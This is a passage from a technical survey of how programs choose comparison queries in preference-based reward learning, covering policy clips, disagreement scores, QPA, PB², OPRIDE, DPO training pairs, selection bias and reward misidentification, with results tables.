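Bhamidipaty and colleagues used a program that compared each prediction with the true next state, so it could rank two errors that a person would find equally absurd or fail to notice. They expect people to help mainly with obvious violations, such as objects that vanish or pass through walls. People would find it much harder to notice the slow drift that a quadratic penalty encourages.

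### Leaving plausibility to the generator

Some recent work replaces the penalty with a generator that rarely produces anything implausible. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or a trajectory in many small steps, are a natural choice. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several that generate whole trajectories. The paper itself uses a diffusion model to learn a reward from existing comparisons and doesn't generate new queries.

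*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) uses a learned model to generate queries that reveal a person's taste in pictures. Four policies each write a prompt, the image generator Stable Diffusion turns the prompts into pictures, and the person picks a favourite. The program chooses the policies by optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics that plans measurements to make the resulting estimates as precise as possible.

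The precision depends on how likely each answer is, which depends on the taste the program has yet to learn. Schacht and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all options are equally likely to be chosen. For two options that differ by d on a single feature, the information is then d²/4. With the true probability p of choosing the first option, it would be p(1 − p)d², which shrinks towards zero as one option becomes the obvious choice. The approximation removes this decline, so it favours extreme contrasts even more strongly than ordinary information gain does. In the main experiments, a fixed prompt vocabulary limits the contrasts, and the image generator produces a recognisable picture from almost any combination of words.

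GPT-4.1-mini, a language model, chose the pictures in place of people, following ten styles such as "watercolor" and "noir". After 50 rounds, the learned preference model correctly predicted about 60 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's further choices among four pictures, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. With fewer rounds, accuracy stayed close to 60 per cent, but it fell when the prompts were chosen at random.

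A polished picture can still mislead the program, because the program describes each option by its prompt, not its pixels. If the prompt asks for bright sunshine but the generator draws an overcast sky, the program records a dislike of sunshine when the person rejects the picture for its clouds. Wang and colleagues guard against a similar failure when they use a language model to make a robot's trajectory worse. Before using the pair, they have the language model confirm that the edited trajectory would lose the comparison.

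## Drawing queries from the behaviour of the agent being trained

If an agent is already practising the task, a program can generate queries without a model of plausible behaviour. It can cut clips from the agent's trajectories and ask which is better. These clips are realistic in that the behaviour they show is physically possible, at least in the environment where the agent practises. That behaviour may still be far from competent, especially early in training.

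### Clips from the current policy

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* describes three processes that run at the same time. The agent practises and adjusts its policy to increase the reward that neural networks predict. A person compares pairs of clips from this practice, each one or two seconds long. The program retrains the networks on all the answers so far. Contractors needed three to five seconds per pair, and with 700 answers, agents on eight simulated robot tasks came close to agents that learned from the true reward. With 900 answers, which took less than an hour, the researchers taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function.

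Clips of real practice can still be hard to judge. They usually begin from different states, so one may look better only because the robot started upright. Short clips also give viewers little context, which the researchers suggest may be why an agent that learned from human answers never passed the first level of the arcade game Qbert. To allow for careless answers, they assumed that the person chooses at random 10 per cent of the time, however large the difference between the clips. A single answer can then multiply the odds between two rewards by at most 19, compared with about 3,000 under the ordinary logistic model in the earlier example with extreme options.

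The program sends queries often at first and then less often, with roughly the same number for each doubling of the training time. When the researchers sent all the queries at the start instead, the networks learned only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and its rallies were extremely long. The early clips probably contained too little skilled play for the answers to show that winning a rally is better than prolonging it.

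### Choosing clips by disagreement

To decide which clips to show, the program trains three reward networks on different random samples of the answers. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, has each network predict the person's choice, and keeps the pairs whose predictions vary most across the networks. If the networks give clip A a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of winning, the variance is 0.11. If all three give it 0.5, the variance is zero, so this score, like information gain, excludes pairs that every network predicts to be tied.

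Selecting pairs by disagreement also favours strong contrasts, but the program has few extremes to choose from. It keeps one in ten of the pairs drawn from the agent's own practice, whereas the driving programs described earlier picked the best of half a million random pairs.

Reports conflict on how well choosing queries by disagreement works. The 2017 researchers call it a crude approximation and found that it did worse than random choice on some tasks. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses disagreement in every experiment because it reliably led to better policies than the alternatives from earlier work. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that elaborate selection rules often beat random choice only marginally, and offer an explanation.

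### Informative for the reward, useless to the agent

Suppose a robot is learning to pick up blocks. The program asks about the clips that would most improve its reward model, and these happen to concern harm to people. The answers improve the reward model overall, but the robot still can't grasp a block. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment. The example also shows a limit of their argument, because the robot will need those answers once it can reach a person.

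The paper's first test for the problem used a small task in which a point moves across a square map to a goal in the far corner. The program could ask eight questions about five-step clips. Whether it chose clips at random or by disagreement, it drew them from everything the agent had done so far, and most came from places the current policy no longer visited. Choosing recent clips led to much faster learning.

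Their remedy, QPA, is a small change to PEBBLE, the method mentioned in the previous section. In their experiments, PEBBLE chooses queries from the agent's last 100 trajectories by disagreement. On most tasks, QPA keeps only the last ten and picks pairs from them at random. It uses a single reward network and does not try to measure how informative a query is.

Hu and colleagues give an error bound to explain why this is reasonable. If the learned reward is wrong by ε per step on average, the error in the estimated long-term value of the current policy is at most

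ε / (1 − γ) + α

where γ is the discount factor and α is the error from estimating long-term value itself. With their γ of 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can grow to 1. The average covers only the states that the current policy visits, so mistakes about other states don't matter for this estimate. They do matter when the agent considers changing its policy, because it then has to judge behaviour it doesn't yet show.

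The table compares average final performance over five runs. A scripted judge that knew the true reward answered the questions.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
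| Opening a door (success rate) | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 300 for both methods in four-legged walking. The full version of QPA also trains the policy more heavily on recent experience and cuts each pair of clips into many shorter pairs, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the queries. But when Hu and colleagues added only the new query selection to PEBBLE, performance improved considerably on the three tasks they tested. When they drew 20 or 50 per cent of QPA's queries from the agent's whole history, performance fell.

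In a small test, two people labelled 100 pairs for the running cheetah, and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. People also caught a fault in the scripted judge, which scored only forward speed and so rated a robot that slid along lying down above one that stood still. Agents trained on the scripted judge's answers sometimes rolled over, while agents trained on human answers moved more naturally.

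### When recent behaviour is too narrow

An agent that keeps improving under one reward soon produces clips that look alike. Hu and colleagues found that shortening the list of recent trajectories to five did not always help, perhaps because the pairs became too similar to be informative. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) describes a worse outcome in a navigation task, where the reward learned from the first four answers favoured the wrong region of the map. After 20 answers, the agent trained with QPA was still in that region, because all of QPA's queries were about it.

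Their solution is to train three agents at once:

1. One agent, the anchor, maximises the learned reward and nothing else.
2. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to guess which agent produced a given state.
3. The other two agents receive a bonus for states that identify them, as long as they earn at least 90 per cent of the anchor's reward.
4. The program compares clips from different agents and uses the answers to update the one reward they all share.

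The bonus is the logarithm of the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct agent. It is −1.1 if all the agents visit the state equally often and 0 if only the correct agent visits it. The 90 per cent rule prevents the agents from becoming different by behaving badly, though only as measured by the learned reward. After each round of answers, the program copies the anchor's networks to the other agents and suspends the bonus while they adapt to the new reward.

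The next table gives average scores on the navigation task, where numbers closer to zero are better.

| Answers | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 |
| 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 |
| 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 |
| 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 |

With very few answers, QPA did worse than PEBBLE, the method it was meant to improve, but at ten answers it overtook both PEBBLE and PB². In a second maze, PB² instead went from the lowest score after eight answers (19, compared with 31 for QPA) to the highest after 20 (146, compared with 111 for QPA). These averages come from only five runs, and QPA's standard deviation on the first task was above 150 in every row but the last.

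On walking and running tasks, Driss and colleagues found that PB² and QPA performed comparably when the simulated judge made no mistakes. They then made the judge choose at random whenever two clips' true rewards differed by less than 10 per cent. In two-legged walking, PB² then scored about 750, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. This test favours a method that makes the two clips in a query different, because the judge errs only on near-ties and assesses strange behaviour perfectly.

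Driss and colleagues also trained several agents without the bonus, each with its own reward network, hoping the networks would differ. The networks ended up very similar, and this version performed about as well as QPA. That similarity may also help explain why choosing queries by disagreement has had mixed results, since when networks agree too early, their disagreement understates how much the program has yet to learn.

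### Choosing from a fixed set of recordings

Sometimes no agent is practising, and the program has only a store of recordings. It asks about some of them and then trains a policy from the same store. Every option shows something that really happened, so the program only has to decide which two to compare. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, make this choice with value functions, which estimate the total future reward from a given state. The program trains several reward networks, derives a value function from each, and looks for the clips A and B that maximise

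|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|

Suppose V₁ gives clips A and B values of 9 and 4, and V₂ gives them 5 and 8. V₁ minus V₂ is 4 on clip A and −4 on clip B, so the score is |4 − (−4)| = 8, and the person's answer will favour one of the two value functions. If V₂ instead gives 6 and 1, the score is zero, because both value functions put clip A ahead by 5.

Yang and colleagues compared this rule with choosing queries at random and choosing them by disagreement between the reward networks, keeping the rest of the training the same. Each method used ten queries about a simulated robot arm. The first row gives the average over all seven tasks.

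| Task | Random | Reward disagreement | Value disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven tasks | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |
| Inserting a peg | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Sweeping | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Reaching | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |

Choosing queries by disagreement about rewards worked no better than choosing them at random. On a different set of ten tasks, OPRIDE averaged 65.3, compared with 30.4 for a method based on reward disagreement. The next-best method, which averaged 57.0, also chooses queries to identify the best policy.

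Some of these scores depend little on the answers. Training from recordings keeps a policy close to the recorded behaviour, so the policy can succeed even with a meaningless reward. On a pushing task, OPRIDE scored 59.1, while training with a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5. In sweeping, the zero reward scored 29.0, slightly more than training with ten random questions, so all of the improvement there came from choosing the questions well.

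### Different rewards, same behaviour

Reward networks can disagree about rewards that don't affect what the agent should do. Yang and colleagues give an example in which two actions end the task with rewards that could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, while two other actions lead to states worth much more. Comparing the first two would resolve the greatest uncertainty about the reward, but the best policy will never take either.

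The same can happen with reward weights. Suppose an aircraft can fly four landings with these features:

- M: (−4, −1), rather jerky but slow at touchdown
- N: (−1, −8), smooth but fast
- P: (−7, −14), poor on both counts
- Q: (−12, −9), also poor on both counts

The person's weight on smoothness is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and the rest is on a slow touchdown.

| Weight on smoothness | M | N | P | Q | Best landing |
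|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.6 | −6.6 | −12.6 | −9.6 | M |
| 0.4 | −2.2 | −5.2 | −11.2 | −10.2 | M |
| 0.6 | −2.8 | −3.8 | −9.8 | −10.8 | M |
| 0.8 | −3.4 | −2.4 | −8.4 | −11.4 | N |

Three different rewards lead to the same landing. If the person never makes a mistake, comparing P with Q yields one bit, because P scores higher under two candidate rewards and Q under the other two. Comparing M with N yields 0.81 bits, because M scores higher under three candidates and N under one. A program that maximises information gain therefore asks about P and Q, the two bad landings.

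That question doesn't improve the aircraft's choice of trajectory. Without it, the program would fly M and be right 75 per cent of the time. If the person picks Q, M is certainly right. If the person picks P, M and N are equally likely to be right, so the overall chance of being right is still 75 per cent. Comparing M with N raises that chance to 100 per cent, so in this case the question with the competent trajectories is also the more useful one.

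The difference between weights of 0.4 and 0.6 could still matter at another airport, where other landings are possible. The regret rule that Wilde and colleagues use, described earlier, compares only trajectories that are best under some candidate, here M and N. To test how well results carry over to new situations in their driving simulation, they drew 40 random users and 200 estimates of each user's weights, then moved the other car to five new starting positions.

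The reward that an estimate lost in the original scene strongly predicted the reward it lost in new scenes, with a correlation of 0.92, while the error in its weights predicted that loss poorly, with a correlation of 0.28. Weights that were almost exactly right gave the best drive everywhere, but sessions with few questions rarely produce weights that accurate. In a third task, where a robot crossed a building, neither measure predicted the loss in new scenes. The task's features described particular areas, so learning a good route between two points revealed little about the areas along other routes.

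### Scoring a query by what its answer changes

The regret rule needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for any reward. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose a rule that doesn't. The designer chooses a function f(w, w′) that measures how similar the consequences of two weight vectors are. The program then picks the query with the highest value of

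Σ over answers E[P(answer | w) · P(answer | w′) · f(w, w′)] / E[P(answer | w)]

where w and w′ are independent draws from the current distribution. The result is the similarity that the program can expect, after hearing the answer, between two rewards that it still considers possible.

For the four landings, let f be 1 if two weight vectors have the same best landing and 0 otherwise. Before any question, two random candidates have the same best landing with probability 0.625. Comparing P with Q would raise this to 0.75, and comparing M with N would raise it to 1. Information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of w. It does not reward narrowing the candidates to different weights that lead to the same behaviour.

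Ellis and colleagues tested several choices of f. One counts two rewards as similar if they predict the same answers to a reference set of queries, and another counts them as similar if they give a set of trajectories similar relative probabilities. Designers can also use their knowledge of the task to fill the reference set with situations that the system will meet. The set doesn't restrict which queries the person sees, so an odd query can still be chosen if its answer helps to predict choices between ordinary trajectories.

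In one experiment, the queries were about a simulated robot arm feeding a patient, and the program had to learn where the spoon should go. The reference set came from a different model of arm, which would later use the reward. Rules based on the reference set produced a more suitable reward than information gain did. They also did better in an artificial task where ten of the 15 features took different values after training. The simulated users gave the answer implied by their reward about 95 per cent of the time. Ellis and colleagues did not test random queries, so the results don't show how much better any of these rules is than choosing queries at random.

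### Pairs of responses from a language model

When people compare two responses to the same prompt, the responses serve as the trajectories. Language models write fluently, so few pairs are as baffling as the crash-or-reverse query. But a pair can still be very different from what the model being trained would write. Researchers call a pair on-policy if that model wrote both responses, and off-policy if other models or people wrote them.

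Many recent experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. *DCRM* (2025) describes two common ways to build off-policy pairs. In one, a reward model judges responses from two sources. In the other, the developers know that one source is generally stronger and always label its response as the winner, so prior knowledge replaces the answer to the query. If the stronger model writes the better response only four times out of five, a fifth of the labels are wrong.

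Off-policy pairs sometimes produce better results than on-policy pairs. *InCo-DPO* (2025) compares the two on Mistral-Base, a model without instruction training. The on-policy pairs consisted of the model's own highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. The off-policy pairs came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model, and produced clearly better results, which the paper suggests was due to the higher quality of the responses. Off-policy pairs did worse than on-policy ones for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already received instruction training. A weak model may learn more from good examples it could not have written, and a capable one from corrections to what it already does.

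How much on-policy pairs help also depends on the type of task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) keeps the training method fixed and changes only the source of the pairs. On-policy pairs helped mostly on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics, and made little difference on open-ended tasks, such as creative writing. The paper concludes that the two kinds of data complement each other and proposes mixing them. Such comparisons are only fair if the same judge labels both kinds of pair. One way to ensure this, described in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), is to relabel an existing off-policy dataset with the preference model used for the rest of the experiment.

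These experiments vary who wrote the responses, whereas Ellis and colleagues varied how the program chose among existing texts. Their program used a Reddit forum on veterinary advice to learn what makes a good comment, and they tested the learned reward on a philosophy forum. The reward scored comments on 11 features, such as readability, sentiment and relevance to the post. Each query compared two comments on the same post, as a reader might. Across 50 simulated views of good writing, the behaviour-based rules again beat information gain.

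The study by Melikidze and colleagues discussed earlier did compare uncertainty-based selection with random choice, and fine-tuning on the pairs with the most uncertain answers worked less well than fine-tuning on random pairs. Yang and colleagues found something similar with robot recordings, where disagreement about the reward poorly predicted which questions would improve the policy.

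## When shaping the queries biases the learned reward

Badly chosen questions waste the person's time. More seriously, they may lead the program to learn the wrong reward, and asking more of them would only increase its confidence in that reward. Under favourable assumptions this can't happen, however the program picks its questions.

### When the selection rule cancels out

Let s(Q | history) be the probability that a program asks query Q, given all earlier queries and answers and whatever the designers have told it about the task. After a session with queries Q₁, Q₂, … and answers a₁, a₂, …, Bayes' rule gives

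P(w | session) ∝ P(w) × ∏ s(Qₜ | history) × P(aₜ | w, Qₜ)

The factor s doesn't contain w, so it multiplies the probability of every weight vector by the same number. Rescaling the posterior to sum to one removes that number and leaves

P(w | session) ∝ P(w) × ∏ P(aₜ | w, Qₜ)

A program that admits only graceful landings and a program that looks for wrecks would therefore reach the same posterior if they asked the same questions and got the same answers. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) recounts that David MacKay used an argument of this kind in 1992 to dismiss worries about selective sampling. Others replied that the argument assumes a correct model.

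The factor s cancels only if, given the recorded session, the choice of query does not depend on w. Suppose an engineer knows from flying with the pilot that he hates hard braking, and she picks the landings accordingly. Her choice is then evidence about w that the update ignores.

Two programs that use the same update can still learn different rewards, because one of them may ask questions that reveal nothing. *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation* (2015) proves that, under certain conditions, a program that always asks the most informative next question converges on the truth. If the unknown has K possible values, all the answers together can supply at most log₂ K bits on average, so the information per question must eventually approach zero. But while two values both remain probable and some available question can tell them apart,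 the best question still offers at least some fixed positive amount of information, so the uncertainty must eventually disappear.

This argument still holds with a plausibility filter if, for every pair of candidate rewards, the filter admits a query that separates them. Choosing realistic queries then changes how fast the program learns, but not what it learns. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues observed this in 1,000 simulated experiments on fitting a curve to noisy measurements (*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, 2022). When the fitted curve had the right form, informative measurements led to the same accuracy as random ones, but sooner.

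### Using a belief only to choose questions

The derivation assumes that the prior and any fixed terms are correct. If a fixed landing reward is wrong or a demonstration is misleading, the error may become part of the posterior. The same error does less harm if the program uses the false belief only to choose questions, because the belief then enters only through s, which cancels.

Designers can keep two priors: a design prior, which contains everything they believe, and a weaker inference prior. The program picks each query by its information gain under the design prior, but learns the reward starting from the inference prior. It updates both distributions on the same answers.

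Suppose the designers put odds of 99 to 1 on a driver preferring a short trip to a smooth one, and they are wrong. If each answer favours the truth by a factor of three, a program with those odds in its inference prior needs five answers before the truth becomes the more probable hypothesis. A program that starts its inference from even odds needs one, though the design prior may have led it to ask a poor question. If the designers are right, starting from even odds gives up evidence worth slightly more than four such answers.

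Merker and colleagues ran the closest test. One of their comparison methods chose queries using knowledge of which features a teacher had neglected, but left the misleading demonstrations in the prior for inference. It recovered the reward more slowly than the method that corrected the prior. Good queries therefore did not make up for a false belief in the inference prior. Merker and colleagues did not test the reverse arrangement, with strong beliefs for choosing queries and weak ones for inference.

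### A reward with one feature too few

Misspecification causes a different problem, which no choice of prior can solve. Suppose a driver's true reward for travelling at speed x is x(2 − x). Standing still is worth 0, the normal speed of 1 is worth 1, and a speed of 3 is worth −3. The program's only feature is speed, so it fits the reward wx.

If the program repeatedly has the driver choose between speeds 0 and 1, the driver picks 1 with probability 0.73. Setting w = 1 makes the fitted reward reproduce that probability exactly. If the choice is between speeds 0 and 3 instead, the fitted difference 3w has to match a true difference of −3, so w = −1.

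| Speeds compared | Chance that the driver picks the faster option | Learned w | Speed a planner chooses between 0 and 3 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.05 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both pairs, equally often | 0.73 and 0.05 | −0.53 | 0 | 0 |

With either pair alone, the program predicts the answers to its own questions perfectly, so those answers don't reveal the error. The ordinary question leads to the worse drive here because the planner extrapolates from it to a speed the driver hates. If a limiter kept the car at or below speed 1, the ordinary question would produce the best possible drive and the unusual one would leave the car parked. If w were equally likely to be positive or negative, choosing questions by information gain would lead the program to start with speeds 0 and 3, because its linear reward model rates the larger difference in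 speed as more informative.

In general, with many answers, w settles at the value that minimises

Σ q(Q) × D(true answer probabilities for Q, predicted probabilities for Q under w)

where q(Q) is the share of questions that are about Q, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If some w makes every D zero, the shares don't matter. If none does, the result is a compromise, and the selection rule determines its terms. In the speed example, w becomes positive only when more than about 85 per cent of the questions compare speeds 0 and 1.

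Adding the feature x² removes the conflict. The reward is now w₁x + w₂x², and the two questions give

w₁ + w₂ = 1 and 3w₁ + 9w₂ = −3

The only solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, which is the true reward, but the program has to ask both questions to find it. If it asks only about speeds 0 and 1, any weights that add up to one fit equally well. A prior centred on zero with equal spread in both directions then makes (0.5, 0.5) the best estimate. That reward gives a speed of 3 a value of 6, which is even further from the truth than the one-feature model's value of 3.

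### Bias in simulated experiments

Sloman and colleagues found the same effect when they fitted a straight line to data from a quadratic curve. Measurements chosen to be informative led to worse predictions across the whole range than measurements chosen at random. The gap was larger when even the best possible line was a poor fit to the true curve.

They also simulated an experiment in which people accept or refuse gambles. Each of the 200 gambles offered a chance of a gain and a chance of a loss, and refusing meant no change. The program used a model in which people maximise expected utility. When the simulated people did so, adaptive and random questions led to equally good predictions. The researchers then simulated people who followed cumulative prospect theory, in which losses count for more than gains and people misjudge probabilities. This theory describes human choices more accurately.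 For these simulated people, adaptive questions led to systematically worse predictions than random ones.

Assuming noisier answers reduced the bias, and in the straight-line experiment a tenfold increase in the assumed standard deviation of the noise removed it. Sloman and colleagues repeated the test with the original choice of measurements and got almost the same improvement, so the benefit did not come from asking better questions. Spreading a model's predictions widely reduces the penalty for being wrong, which helps prediction but not necessarily planning. In the speed example, halving the assumed consistency of the answers to the question about 0 and 3 changes the learned w from −1 to −2, and the car still doesn't move.

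It might seem that the solution is to ask about situations like those the system will meet. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, show that this is only part of it. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best approximation the model allows, and f̂ the approximation it has learned. The average squared error in use is

E(f̂ − f*)² = E(f̄ − f*)² + E(f̂ − f̄)² + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

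More data can't reduce the squared difference between f̄ and f*, but the last term can be negative. Suppose the true value at some point is 1 and the best available line gives 2. A program that learns 1.5 has a squared error of 0.25, while one that learns 2.5 has a squared error of 2.25. Both are equally far from the best line, but the first program's learning error partly offsets the model's error, while the second's adds to it.

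Tang and colleagues tested two acquisition functions based on this analysis. One multiplies information gain by a factor that favours questions similar to the situations where the learned reward will be used. The other also favours points where the two errors are likely to offset each other. Since f̄ is unknown, the program trains a stand-in that fits the data but disagrees with the current predictions.

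On a straight-line task much like the speed example, favouring representative questions worked better than choosing by information gain or at random, and the full method did best. The full method also did best at locating sound sources and at modelling how a drug leaves the body, but in those two tasks its questions resembled the situations of use less than any other method's did. A good set of questions therefore need not be representative. The method also takes extra tuning because its settings interact, and Tang and colleagues did not test it on preferences.

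### Reweighting the answers

Another remedy keeps the questions and changes how much each answer counts. If the program picked a question with a higher probability than random choice would have, the answer counts for less, and if it picked an unlikely question, the answer counts for more. For the mth question out of M, chosen from a pool of N with probability q, Farquhar and colleagues use the weight

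v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

Suppose a program asks 100 questions from a pool of 1,000. The first question's weight is 0.19 if the program was ten times as likely to choose it as random choice would be, and 9.1 if it was a tenth as likely. In Bayesian reward learning, the weight could serve as an exponent on the likelihood of the answer.

The weights improved linear regression, where a few well-chosen points were enough to fit a nearly optimal line. When Farquhar and colleagues trained neural networks to classify images, the weights made no difference or did slight harm. Such networks fit their training examples too closely, so their training error underestimates their error on new examples. Actively chosen examples tend to be hard, which raises the estimate. Removing this upward bias with the weights left the underestimate uncorrected.

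Reweighting works only if every query in the pool has some chance of being asked. It therefore fails when a filter gives some queries a probability of zero, or when a program always asks the highest-scoring query. Farquhar and colleagues suggest asking a random query some of the time. Even then, *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that the selection differs from a random sample in its level of detail.

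Reweighting can also discard most of the information in the data. Suppose 90 of 100 questions compare speeds 0 and 3, and ten compare 0 and 1, while everyday driving presents these choices in the opposite proportions. The correct weights are then 1/9 and 9, and the weighted answers carry about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. Reweighting changes the learned w from −0.90 to 0.16. This gives the best linear reward for everyday choices, but a planner that maximises it still drives at speed 3. Reweighting fits the reward to a fixed set of situations, and a planner doesn't stay within that set.

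### Rewards that ordinary queries can't tell apart

A model that can represent the true reward can still learn the wrong one if the queries leave out some kinds of behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, tested each network on new comparisons, and then trained a robot to maximise the reward the network had learned.

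| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon should end up at the patient's mouth. Let d be its distance from the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. A sensible reward includes −|d|, but the network learned something closer to −d, which scores a spoon behind the patient's head higher than one at the mouth. The two rewards are identical when the spoon approaches from the front, as it did in almost all the trajectories. Any answer comparing two such trajectories is equally likely under both rewards, so collecting more of these answers would not help distinguish them.

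A plausibility filter would probably remove the few trajectories that could have revealed the error, which show a robot feeding the back of someone's head. People can leave a similar gap in the data by skipping queries. When Tien and colleagues simulated a user who skipped every pair in which both options were poor, the learned reward predicted new answers at least as well as one learned from a perfect user, but it produced far worse behaviour.

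Reddy and colleagues illustrate the same gap with the trolley problem, in which a train will hit several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer. One possible reward counts only the number of people harmed, and another forbids diverting harm onto anyone. The two agree when one track is empty or when fewer people are on the current track than on the other. They differ only in the rare scene where diverting the train harms fewer people but still harms someone.

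*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a related failure in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Agents could learn to run right instead of collecting the coin, even though they trained on the true reward. Training therefore needs varied situations even when the reward is correct.

One could penalise the planner for straying from the behaviour that the comparisons covered. Tien and colleagues tested one such penalty, but the agents exploited the penalised reward too and performed even worse. Other penalties may work better.

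### What happens when people see only acceptable behaviour

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) warn that rewards learned only from acceptable behaviour over-reward behaviour that people reject, and they argue that developers of robot reward models should collect far more examples of bad behaviour. Merker and colleagues kept unacceptable movements in their coffee study partly because of this warning.

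Tian and colleagues tested three reward models that score a robot's progress from video. One was trained on expert demonstrations and artificially altered versions of them, one was GPT-5 with instructions to analyse the frames, and one was a vision-language model fine-tuned on progress labels. They compared the models' rankings of real robot attempts with people's. The models put 72 to 77 per cent of pairs in the right order for picking up and placing objects, and 52 to 62 per cent for using tools, where guessing would achieve 50.

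These figures measure whether a model ranks attempts correctly, which it can do while still scoring all of them too high. The evidence for over-rewarding comes mainly from individual videos. In one, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl it was told to avoid, and the predicted reward keeps rising.

The researchers then gave GPT-5 examples of failures. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks, and adding step-by-step scores for the failures improved it by about 10 per cent on the hardest ones. GPT-5 generated the scores, but the researchers selected those that agreed with human preferences, so some of the gain may come from human feedback about the task rather than from seeing failures.

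None of the three models learned from a person's answers to filtered queries, and Tian and colleagues did not train the same model with and without a filter. Their study therefore makes the warning plausible for filtered queries but does not test it directly. Merker and colleagues used a reward that was a weighted sum of known features, and such a reward can be learned from queries that show only acceptable movements. A person's choice between two safe paths at different distances from a laptop helps reveal how much weight distance should get, and the reward applies the same weight when it scores a collision.

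The risk is greatest for a feature that never varies among acceptable trajectories. If no admitted drive includes a collision, the answers give no information about the weight on collisions, and its estimate stays at the centre of the prior. Suppose that centre is zero and the true weight is −5. A plan that gains one unit of reward by saving time but causes one collision then scores +1, when its true reward is −4. People nearly always dislike what a filter removes, so such errors tend to make bad behaviour look too good. A prior that penalises collisions would prevent this error without showing anyone a crash.

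The program needs examples for features that nobody anticipated, but real failures are hard to collect because robots break things and someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. Tian and colleagues suggest saving the failures that already happen during testing and adding simulated ones. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use comparisons in *Robometer* to learn from failed attempts, since ranking two attempts is easier than judging how much progress each made at every moment. They report rewards that generalise better than those of earlier methods.

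### Unusual questions and richer rewards

Reserving some questions for unusual behaviour directly addresses poor coverage. The earlier program with the features x and x² asked only about speeds 0 and 1 and settled on the weights (0.5, 0.5). Its estimate implies that the driver would choose a speed of 3 over standing still with probability 0.998. If asked, the driver will almost certainly choose to stand still, and that one answer multiplies the odds of the true reward over the estimate by about 385. If the response model assumes that a tenth of answers are random, the factor is still about 17. A few unusual questions can therefore rule out a gross error, though they won't measure the weights precisely.

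Reddy and colleagues tested such questions in their navigation task. Their program could generate questions about states it had never visited. It learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Programs limited to trajectories from the training environment learned about none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. As in the rest of the study, no person supplied the labels. Sloman and colleagues also recommend some exploratory questions, but did not test them.

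Unusual questions can do harm if the reward is too simple. For the program that fits only wx, w becomes negative and the car stops when more than about 15 per cent of the session's questions are unusual. The share of unusual questions and the complexity of the reward therefore have to increase together.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) supports the case for richer rewards. The study simulated 30 users of assistive devices, whose preferences depended nonlinearly on the outcomes of a control setting and on interactions between those outcomes. With actively chosen questions, a linear reward stopped improving before it could predict 90 per cent of choices, while a Gaussian process, a flexible model that can fit many smooth curves, kept improving.

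They also found that removing relevant features sharply increased the errors, while adding irrelevant ones did modest damage. When Tien and colleagues removed the position of the food from the reward model's inputs, the feeding robot's success rate fell from 97 to 4 per cent, because it learned to bring the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it.

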